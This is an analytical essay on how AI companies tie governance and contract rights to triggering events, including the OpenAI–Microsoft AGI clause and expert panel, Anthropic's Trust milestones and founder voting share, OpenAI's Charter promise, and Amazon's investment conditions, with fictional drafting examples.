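Musk sued again in federal court that August, this time asking the court to declare the whole licence void. If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4o, other recent models and OpenAI's next generation were AGI. That ruling would have required a judge to classify models that OpenAI hadn't finished. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* reproduces the part of the complaint that deals with the licence.

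The case then turned to Musk's donations and what OpenAI had promised in return. In May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected his argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 formed an express contract, but let him pursue a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied one (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims*, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that there was no evidence of any restrictions on Musk's donations (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's case that May.

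No reported ruling decided whether any model was AGI. By the time of the verdict, OpenAI and Microsoft had already agreed to terms that didn't depend on the answer. OpenAI had released GPT-4 more than three years earlier and had long since replaced it with better models. Even if Musk had won a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, it would have come too late to control who could sell the model while it was valuable.

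### The expert panel of October 2025

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. The two companies announced that after OpenAI declares AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel". TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* called this one of the most important changes in the contract.

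OpenAI had to declare AGI before the panel could verify it. The panel could block a declaration, but nothing in the announcement let it begin an inquiry or let Microsoft or a member of the public request one. The panel therefore protected Microsoft against an early declaration but did not address the danger Musk had described, that the board would never declare AGI.

The companies may have thought OpenAI was unlikely to stay silent about reaching AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to continue until the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare it. But a company might stay silent to avoid regulation, or because a partner had offered it something better. A contract could guard against this by having the panel examine the company's best model every January, even if the company has declared nothing.

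The announcement also describes the triggering moment in different ways. Microsoft's exclusive rights last "until" AGI. Limits on how much computing power Microsoft may use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology apply before AGI is "declared". OpenAI stops paying Microsoft a share of its revenue when the panel "verifies" AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI in March and the panel rejected the declaration in September, then on a literal reading the limits on computing power would end in March, even though the panel later found that there was no AGI. The unpublished contract may well prevent this.

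It is also unclear who at OpenAI had to declare AGI. In earlier descriptions, the nonprofit's board made the decision, but the announcement refers only to "OpenAI", which by then included both a foundation and a public benefit corporation. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have treated Altman's podcast remark that "we built AGI" as a declaration, although he was chief executive and the panel provision was in force. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by requiring a written notice, approved by a named board and delivered to the other party.

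OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish the rest of the procedure either. These are the main gaps:

- The announcement doesn't say who appoints the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies would do so together. If each had to approve every member, Microsoft could have delayed a finding by rejecting candidates.
- There is no published standard of proof. Experts who think it 60% likely that a model qualifies would verify AGI if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if they must be nearly certain.
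- Nobody outside the companies knows what access the experts would have had. If OpenAI could choose the demonstrations, it could show the tasks its model did best. Experts would need to choose their own tasks and see the failures.
- There is no published deadline, although OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft while the panel deliberated.
- An even-numbered panel could split equally, and the announcement doesn't explain whether a tie counts as a rejection.
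- Nor does it mention an appeal, or how long OpenAI would have to wait after a rejection before declaring AGI again.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* argues that without public standards or independent oversight, the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That is probably too strong. A private procedure can be fair to both parties, and Microsoft and OpenAI each had a reason to insist on fair rules because they wanted opposite results. The criticism is more persuasive on behalf of the public, which had an interest in whether powerful technology remained under a commercial licence but had no say in choosing the experts and no way to check their reasoning.

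There is no public sign that the companies ever formed the panel. Neither has named a member, and OpenAI made no formal declaration for a panel to examine before the April 2026 agreement ended the arrangement. The companies may have agreed on candidates in private or planned to choose them only after a declaration. The panel provision lasted six months and produced no finding that other drafters could learn from.

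### Expert determination and arbitration

Even a detailed procedure does not settle what happens if the losing side goes to court. Under Delaware law, that depends heavily on whether the panel acts as an expert or as an arbitrator.

An arbitrator is a private judge who can decide both what happened and what the contract means. A court can set aside the decision for reasons such as corruption, clear bias, seriously unfair procedure, or a ruling on something the parties never gave the arbitrator power to decide. An ordinary mistake about the contract usually isn't enough.

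In an expert determination, the parties ask someone with special knowledge to settle a particular question of fact, often an accounting figure. The expert's answer can be final, but unless the contract provides otherwise, a court still decides what the contract means and whether the expert answered the right question.

The leading Delaware case on this distinction is *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018). A merger agreement sent disputes about a payment to an accounting firm and described the firm as an expert and not an arbitrator. The Court of Chancery held that this wording allowed the firm to settle disputed figures but left interpretation of the agreement to the court. Delaware's Supreme Court endorsed the approach in 2023 in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma*.

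A lot of money can depend on the distinction. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business under a contract that adjusted the price after closing. It then claimed more than $2 billion, mainly by arguing that the seller's past accounts had broken accounting rules, and wanted an independent auditor to decide the claim. The Delaware Supreme Court refused because the contract gave the auditor only an expert's narrow role in adjusting the price, which didn't cover a claim large enough to change the whole deal.

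In a finding of AGI, the facts would be hard to separate from the meaning of the contract. Suppose the testing firm finds that Larkspur's model completed 412 of the 500 jobs, but that in 41 of those 412, an engineer clicked "approve" before the model placed an order. If approval counts as human help under the contract, the model completed only 371 jobs without help, fewer than the 400 the trigger requires.

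If the testing firm is an expert, both counts are facts for it to settle, but Dunmore can ask a court what "without human help" means. If the firm is an arbitrator, its reading of those words will probably stand, even if a judge would have read them differently. The Charter's definition would cause many more such disputes, over "highly autonomous", "most" and "economically valuable work". The company that lost before an expert panel could argue that the panel had measured the model correctly but misunderstood the definition.

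The words "expert panel" and "verify" suggest that OpenAI and Microsoft intended an expert determination, but they aren't conclusive, because a court would look at the powers that the full agreement gave the panel. The agreement might also have called for the law of a state other than Delaware. If it did provide for an expert determination under Delaware law, a finding of AGI could have led to a lawsuit instead of ending the dispute.

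Arbitration is more final, but it could let a few people end rights worth billions of dollars through a mistake that no court would correct. Larkspur and Dunmore might do better to have the testing firm count the completed jobs and an arbitrator decide, within 30 days, any dispute about the meaning of "human help". They would also need to agree who keeps the exclusivity during those 30 days. If Dunmore keeps it, the delay is worth about $40 million to Dunmore even if it loses the dispute.

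## Using dates, money raised and departures as triggers

Anthropic gave its Trust a growing share of the board in stages that depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, so it did not need to define AGI or have anyone test a model. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it added a second milestone provision, under which the co-founders lose their voting control after enough of them have left. Outsiders can check dates, funding and departures much more easily than the arrival of AGI, but the documents still left some room to dispute these events or influence their timing.

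### From committee to Trust

The idea of the Trust goes back to Anthropic's first funding round, the Series A of May 2021. The investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that wouldn't elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and its board spent a year choosing the first trustees.

The Trust replaced the committee when the Series C closed in 2023. Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create the Class T stock and issued it only to the Trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust would at first elect one director on a planned board of five, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

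The Trust's right to notice of large stock transfers, like its right to seats, began on a set date. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from June 2024, notes that from July 2024 the company had to give the Trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. Without notice, the Trust might have learned of a new owner only after the sale.

### The $6 billion milestone

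The last stage starts on what the certificate calls the "Final Phase-In Date". According to the definition quoted in a comment below the June 2024 post, this is the earlier of 24 May 2027 and the date eight months after the board "determines that the Corporation has achieved $6 billion in Total Funds Raised".

The fixed date probably comes from Anthropic's Series C funding round. The *Anthropic Report* (2024) by Notice, a firm that collects data on private companies' shares, dates the round's announcement to 24 May 2023, exactly four years before the fixed date. That interval matches Anthropic's promise of a majority within four years.

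The second date depended on how quickly Anthropic could raise money. The amounts and announcement dates below are Notice's.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | May 2021 | $125 million | $0.12 billion |
| Series B | April 2022 | $982 million | $1.11 billion |
| Series C | May 2023 | $446 million | $1.55 billion |
| Series D | March 2024 | $5,544 million | $7.10 billion |
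| Further funding | November 2024 | $4,000 million | $11.10 billion |

When Anthropic created the Class T stock, it had raised about a quarter of the $6 billion. It passed the milestone with the Series D less than a year later, and it seems to have needed Amazon's money to do so. According to the same comment, Amazon paid Anthropic $2.75 billion in March 2024. If Notice's figure for the Series D includes that payment, the total without it would have been about $4.35 billion.

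The June 2024 post gives November 2024 as the Final Phase-In Date, which is eight months after the Series D was announced on 28 March 2024. It would have been hard to give that date five months in advance unless the board had already made its finding. The November date implies that the board did so in March, but the month is an inference because no published document records the finding.

If that is right, the board had at most a few days between the announcement and the end of March, so it either acted almost immediately or counted money before it had arrived. The funding milestone gave the Trust its right to a majority about two and a half years before the fixed date would have.

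The earlier stages are harder to reconstruct. According to the post, the Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023 and would gain the right to a second seat in July 2024. July is four months after March, so the second stage may have depended on the same finding about funding, with a shorter wait. It could also have had a fixed date; the certificate would show which.

The board later grew to seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026, under the certificate Anthropic had as a private company.

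| Directors the Trust could elect | From | What set the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | September 2023, as planned | Probably the calendar |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Unclear |
| Three of five | November 2024 | The $6 billion finding, probably made in March 2024 |
| Four of seven | February 2026 | Apparently an amendment that enlarged the board |

The Trust gained the right to each seat on these dates, but the seats were filled later. The last row also shows the risk of granting a fixed number of seats. If a document gives the holder three seats and the company later expands its board from five to seven, the holder loses its majority. Promising a majority is safer than promising a number of seats. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the authorized members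 of the board.

### The board's own finding

The eight months began only when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, not when Anthropic raised it. The commenter who quoted the definition missed this and reasoned that the Trust probably had its third seat because Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion.

In March 2024 Anthropic had not yet announced any director elected by the Trust, so the directors chosen by founders and investors were probably deciding when the Trust could outvote them. This is close to letting the party that would lose control certify the trigger. The risk of a self-interested decision was smaller than it would be between two rival companies, because the founders had wanted the Trust. But a later board, or one under pressure from a new investor, might have felt differently about it.

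The word "determines" gave the board some control over timing. The quoted definition sets no deadline for a finding and no consequence if the directors never consider the question. A three-month delay in the finding would have delayed the Trust's majority by three months. Directors must act in good faith, and the Trust, as a stockholder, could probably have sued if they had refused to acknowledge an obvious fact. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a short delay, which might end before a judge rules.

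Anthropic had some control over "Total Funds Raised". The capital letters suggest that the certificate defines the term elsewhere, and that definition determines which money counts and when. An investor may promise money in one year and pay it in the next, or lend money through notes that later turn into shares, as Amazon did for part of its stake. Zinner reports that those notes converted only when Anthropic went public. If the definition had covered only sales of stock, some of Amazon's money might not have counted until November 2026.

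In March 2024 the margin was about $1.1 billion. If the board had found a reason to exclude slightly more than that, the Trust would have had to wait eight months longer for its third seat, until 22 July 2025, because the next funding in Notice's list came on 22 November 2024. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic considered this.

Anthropic's listing shows how much accurate counts of money raised can differ. The main public offering raised $81.3 billion from 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had also taken up their option on another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Adding the $26 billion of shares sold privately to seven companies at the same time gives almost $120 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing stockholders selling their shares, and after fees Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

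Not all of the $117 billion was new funding, either. Google and the chipmaker AMD had already agreed to provide financing under certain conditions, and Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of what they paid in November reduced what Anthropic could draw from them later. A total that included promised funding would already have included that $12.5 billion. The whole transaction would meet a contract milestone of $100 billion, but the public offering alone would not.

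A drafter can remove most of this discretion by leaving out the finding. The trigger could occur on the day the company's total cash from selling stock and convertible notes since its founding reaches $6 billion, even if the board is unaware of it. The company would have ten days to notify the holder. An outside auditor would settle any dispute about the total, and Delaware courts are used to leaving that kind of question to an accountant.

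The eight-month wait is easier to defend. It probably gave the trustees time to find and interview directors, and everyone else time to prepare for a different board. But a known date months away gives opponents time to change the document before the right takes effect, so the waiting period needs the same protection against amendment as the right itself.

### What an outer date does

The 24 May 2027 date limited how long the board could have delayed the Trust's third seat, even if the directors had never made a finding or had interpreted "Total Funds Raised" as narrowly as they could.

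Suppose Dunmore, the fictional cloud company, has exclusivity worth $40 million a month and is the certifier for the milestone that would end it. A Larkspur model meets that milestone on 1 January 2028. With no outer date, Dunmore could stall indefinitely. If the exclusivity ends on 1 January 2030 regardless, Dunmore can gain at most $960 million by stalling for two years. That is still a lot of money, so an outer date doesn't make a biased certifier acceptable, but it lets Larkspur work out the worst case before signing.

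This works only because Anthropic's definition takes the *earlier* of the two dates. If it took the later one, the Trust would have had to wait until May 2027 even if the company had already raised the money, and the board could have made it wait forever by withholding its finding.

The 2019 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made some rights depend on AGI, and no fixed date for those rights to change is publicly known. Part of the reason may be that a fixed date commits the parties to a transfer even if the milestone is never reached. Had Anthropic stopped growing in 2023 and become a small software company, the Trust would still have gained a majority of its board in 2027. Anthropic could accept that because a trust overseeing a harmless company does little damage. Under a fixed date, Microsoft would have given up valuable rights whether or not OpenAI had built anything remarkable.

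### The founders' share

By the time Anthropic prepared to list, the Trust had already reached its board majority. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders special voting power for the first time, to help protect them from outside stockholders. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

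The result was the Class F share, whose creation also depended on an event. Anthropic was to issue it immediately before the public offering was complete. "The IPO date" would have been ambiguous, because Anthropic set the price on 18 November, trading began on 19 November and the sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The Class F share therefore probably came into existence on the 20th, after the public had been trading Class A shares for a day.

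The Founder LLC holds the share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) lists the LLC's members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the seven directs its vote, so any four of them can decide a general stockholder matter even if every other investor votes against them. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus, confirms that the share has 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Trust elects the other four, one of whom needs an additional approval.

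The rest of the share structure keeps the founders' percentage stable. New stock can't dilute the Class F share, and some of the largest holders have only non-voting Class N shares. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received about 5% of the company.

Class N also contains a small trigger. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. All Class A shares split 49.9% of the vote, so the sale would reduce other Class A holders' voting power but not the founders'.

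Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. If Class A holders favour a proposal by 60 to 40, for example, the Class F votes divide the same way and the proposal passes with 60% overall. The other stockholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders deadlock. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, but six can, and even seven might deadlock over a board seat if there are several candidates and none gets four votes.

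This fallback gives the founders a reason to agree, because they all lose influence if they don't. It also gives a minority some leverage. In a group of six, three founders who prefer the public's likely choice can get it by refusing to compromise.

### When the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. That would take five departures.

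Suppose five founders have left, the fifth on 1 March 2032. The 90 days would end on 30 May. This waiting period prevents a sudden loss of control after, say, a plane crash, and gives the remaining founders and the board time to prepare. With three members, the share still carries its full 50.1%. If the majority rule still applies, two people could control the general vote of a company that investors valued at well over a trillion dollars.

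Even the list of founders caused confusion at Anthropic. Ben Mann has been at the company since its founding in January 2021, and it called him a co-founder in an announcement on 14 October 2026. Twelve days later, a footnote in its S-1 excluded him from the Founder LLC and described him as "often referred to as a co-founder". Dario Amodei had put the number of co-founders at seven in 2024. If Mann had counted, a majority would have been five instead of four, and six people would have had to leave before the share disappeared. Anthropic avoided a later dispute by fixing the LLC's membership, which is better than relying on the word "founder".

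Deciding when someone has left can also be hard. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, lists four ways for a founder to lose membership: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". Death is easy to verify, but a founder who moves to an unpaid advisory role may or may not have quit, and "cause" requires someone to judge the founder's behaviour. A drafter should specify who makes that judgement, especially if the other founders would gain influence from a removal.

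The rule evidently treats giving shares away differently from selling them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price. The rule lets founders give generously without losing power, but it also separates their votes from most of their financial stake. Investors usually dislike this because the people in control then have less to lose from a bad decision.

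Whether successors count toward the number of founders matters most. Lichtenberg describes a count of the original seven founders. The Reuters report says the sunset begins when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain, and mentions a transition period, which may be the same 90 days. Dina adds that the founders can name confidential, ranked successors. If successors count, a replacement could join on 20 May 2032 in the example above, bring the membership back to three and preserve the share. The founders' control might then last long after they had left, and stockholders couldn't predict who would hold it because the names are secret.

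These accounts describe the September draft and the October filing, so anyone relying on the sunset should check the wording on successors in the final prospectus. The sunset limits control to the working lives of seven people unless it also counts their successors, in which case it might never take effect.

### The staggered board

After the Class F share disappears, only the Class A holders have the general vote. They can then elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, but not all at once. KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term.

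If all directors were elected annually, an investor who bought a majority of the Class A shares could replace all three of those directors at one meeting. With a staggered board, only one group of seats comes up for election each year, so if each group contains one of the three, the investor would need three annual meetings, spanning about two years. Even then, the Trust's four directors would outnumber the new ones.

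Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections because investors prefer them. Anthropic's board becomes staggered only when the founders can no longer block a buyer themselves, so the event that removes one defence also introduces a weaker one. This technique is useful to a drafter who worries about what happens immediately after a sunset.

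Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through the Class F share, and the Trust to run it once enough of them have left. Their departure would change the Trust's influence more than its legal rights. The Trust elects four of seven directors both before and after the founders leave, and its own share has no expiry date. But while the Class F share exists, Mowshowitz argues, the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support.

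### What these events measure

The questions that exposed the problems with AGI definitions and profit tests give better answers here, with one exception.

| Event | Can both sides observe it? | Can one side cause or delay it? | Does it track danger or benefit? | Early or late? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 May 2027 | Yes | Only by changing the document | Barely | Could be either |
| $6 billion raised | Yes, once "raised" has a definition | Yes, through the timing of a round or a finding | Loosely | Early, at Anthropic |
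| Fewer than three founders | Mostly, apart from removals for cause | Yes, by staying on or, perhaps, naming successors | No | Probably late |

Money raised is somewhat related to danger because it pays for the computers that train powerful models. The milestone also worked reasonably well in practice. The Trust had a right to a majority in late 2024, before Anthropic built Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited group because of its cybersecurity abilities. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, so the $6 billion milestone came early, at about 4% of that total. A check on a company's leaders is better too early than too late, because an early one may annoy a young company but a late one may miss the decision it was created for.

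But this outcome depended on Anthropic's need for outside money. Its operations generated a net $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and a company in that position can build larger models without raising money. A lab inside a big technology company might never hold a funding round. A fixed fundraising threshold also becomes easier to reach as investors grow more enthusiastic, even if the technology stays the same.

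Computing power might be a closer measure. AMD's agreement with Anthropic used a similar one. AMD was to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, which both companies can count. But a chip count would miss a lab that learned to train a dangerous model on fewer chips, and it wouldn't distinguish chips that serve existing customers from chips that train the next model.

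Anthropic did tie a smaller right to model capability. According to loops, the pre-listing certificate required the company to notify the Trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. People could argue about what "sufficiently capable" means, but a mistake would result in an unnecessary or missed notice, so the vagueness is much easier to tolerate here than in a trigger that controls a majority of the board.

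Even a majority of the board doesn't settle who makes a particular decision about a model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

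The departure trigger should be judged by a different standard, because Anthropic didn't design it to track the technology. The S-1 justifies the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is why they have control, it makes sense for it to end when they leave, and counting the founders who remain is a good test. Confidential successors would undermine this justification, since stockholders can't judge whether people they can't identify are equally well equipped.

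The trigger could also take effect at a bad time. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together in 2020, and they could leave together again. Suppose five of them resigned because they thought a new model was too dangerous to release. Ninety days later, unless successors had replaced them, the two remaining founders would lose the Class F share, and the general vote would pass to investors who might want the model released. The Trust, however, would still elect four of the seven directors.

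## Choosing what the trigger changes

Anthropic's funding milestone and its founders' departures both affect votes. A trigger can also change access to technology, money, a duty to act, or oversight.

Larkspur, the fictional lab, and Dunmore, its cloud partner, could attach any of them to the same event. When a Larkspur model completes 80% of the 500 engineering jobs without human help, the contract could:

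- give Larkspur's founders another seat on the board (votes);
- end Dunmore's exclusive right to sell the models (access);
- oblige Dunmore to invest another $1 billion (money);
- oblige Larkspur to stop training larger models for six months (a duty to act);
- let an outside panel block the model's release (oversight).

Board votes give their holder influence over everything the board decides, while oversight rights cover only certain decisions. A duty to act has little effect unless someone has the right to enforce it. One trigger can also change several things at once. The AGI clause, for example, affected both Microsoft's licence and its revenue share.

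### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

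OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described this promise as part of how the company was set up, listing it with the cap on investors' returns as a way to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. But the cap was a term of OpenAI's deals with investors, while the promise appeared only in a statement of mission.

The suggested trigger is a forecast, and the Charter doesn't say who decides whether it has been met. OpenAI would therefore have judged for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. A company that has spent years trying to beat a rival is unlikely to decide either question in the rival's favor.

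More than one rival could also qualify, since more than one lab can succeed. Suppose OpenAI thinks Anthropic has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and Google DeepMind a 55% chance. Both chances are better than even, and the Charter doesn't specify which lab to assist. The promise also covers only a project that gets close "before we do". If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is already AGI, as OpenAI president Greg Brockman personally believes, no rival can get there first, so the promise can never apply.

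In practice, the promise depended on OpenAI's board, because it is hard to see who else could have enforced it. A rival lab hadn't signed anything or given anything in return, and a judge couldn't easily have ordered OpenAI to provide assistance whose terms were still to be negotiated. State attorneys general supervise charities, so an attorney general could have argued that OpenAI's nonprofit was neglecting its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. But OpenAI could have replied that it was pursuing that mission by other means.

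There is no public record of anyone invoking it. The closest event came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman and approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger (Palazzolo, *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). A merger would have ended competition between the two companies, but Palazzolo's source described the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, which he quickly declined to do. Neither report indicates that the directors thought Anthropic was within two years of AGI.

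Carrying out the promise could also have broken the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A company can decide alone to stop competing, but the Charter's "case-by-case agreements" would have been agreements between competitors. A promise to share safety research would probably be easier to defend in court than a promise to withhold products.

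It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in April *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out five new principles, which Euronews (2026) interpreted as dropping the promise. In June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that these principles guide its work. OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the promise without formally withdrawing it. It could do this because no one else had a right to be consulted.

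There is a reasonable argument for dropping the 2018 promise. Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". If every careful lab joined the leader, the leader would face less pressure to rush but would also have fewer competitors to restrain it. The 2018 promise makes sense if a race is more dangerous than concentrated power, and the 2026 principles make sense if the reverse is true. The disagreement is real, although the newer view also suits the company's commercial interests.

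A drafter who wants a duty of this kind should make it much narrower. Larkspur could contract with one named rival to lend it 40 safety researchers for a year if an outside firm finds that the rival's model has passed the engineering test. The rival could sue if the researchers never arrived.

### Amazon's $35 billion

The terms of Amazon's investment in OpenAI are much better documented, because Amazon is a listed company and disclosed them to its stockholders. On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at the end of March and, according to OpenAI's announcement, another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met".

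Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), although the wording above suggests that it had to wait for the conditions. The triggers only determined when it had to buy them, which was once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The commitment would lapse on 31 December 2028 at the latest.

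The contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is public, but with its most interesting definition redacted. It calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event" and omits the meaning. The procedure is visible, though:

- OpenAI must notify Amazon within two business days of the event.
- Amazon must buy all the remaining shares five business days after it receives the notice.
- If OpenAI sends the notice late, Amazon gets the same number of extra days but still has to pay.

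This provision is better drafted than Anthropic's $6 billion milestone provision, where the waiting period began only when the board made a finding. Here the event itself creates the obligation, and a late notice can't cancel it. The visible text names no outside certifier, so OpenAI, which would receive the money, makes the first claim that the event has happened. Amazon could dispute that claim in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

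A drafter who read only Amazon's 8-K could misunderstand the listing trigger. The 8-K refers to OpenAI completing a listing, but the contract tied payment to earlier steps. Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever was later. Since OpenAI had to give at least six weeks' notice, Amazon would probably have paid before the shares began trading. Unless a redacted condition prevented it, Amazon would have owed the money even if OpenAI had then called off the listing.

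#### Was the milestone AGI?

Two days before the deal, The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on AGI or a listing. *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that the terms were still under negotiation and that Reuters couldn't verify them. Amazon's filings confirm the listing trigger but not the AGI one.

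Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* takes this as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. But Altman's statement could be true even if the redacted milestone was AGI, because reaching it would trigger a payment, not end the deal.

#### Why Amazon paid early

Amazon had paid the full $35 billion by the end of July 2026, with $13.7 billion invested in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares by then, and in September it ruled out doing so in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay*).

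Amazon gave no reason for paying. Neither trigger had occurred, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. People familiar with the matter said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April. The new terms let OpenAI offer all its services through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over the Amazon partnership. If this account is right, the event that mattered most to Amazon was the end of a legal dispute, which may not have been among the triggers.

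The contract also fixed the price at about $688 a share, with Amazon to buy 50,895,254 shares for just under $35 billion. If OpenAI became more valuable, Amazon could use its early-payment right to buy at the old price. If OpenAI became less valuable, the triggers could still force Amazon to buy. Because Amazon used its right first, nobody had to argue about what the secret milestone meant. The full payment also ended the commitment, so none of this money can now depend on AGI.

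### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may receive more shares if the company becomes valuable enough. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received 26% of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain shares later on agreed terms. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant will give the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price increases "greater than tenfold after 15 years".

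A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. If the 15 years run from the restructuring, they end in October 2040.

The published sentence leaves three important terms unclear, including the measure. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) calls the trigger a "valuation milestone", but a company's valuation also rises when it sells new shares. If OpenAI doubled its number of shares over the period, its share price would have risen only fivefold at a valuation of $5 trillion. The company would have to be worth more than $10 trillion to meet a test based on share price.

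"After 15 years" could mean on the fifteenth anniversary or at any time from then on. Suppose the price is 12 times its starting level in 2036, 8 times in October 2040 and 11 times in 2042. The Foundation would get nothing if the test applies only on the anniversary, but would get its shares in 2042 if it also applies afterward. A test that could be met at any time *within* 15 years would have given it the shares in 2036.

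The size of the warrant matters most, and OpenAI hasn't published it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, points out that nobody outside the company knows what "significant" means. He had argued that the nonprofit should have kept more than half of the company in a fair exchange, because it was giving up most of the profits that OpenAI would make if AGI went well. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* presents the warrant as OpenAI's answer to the complaint that the nonprofit got an unfair deal.

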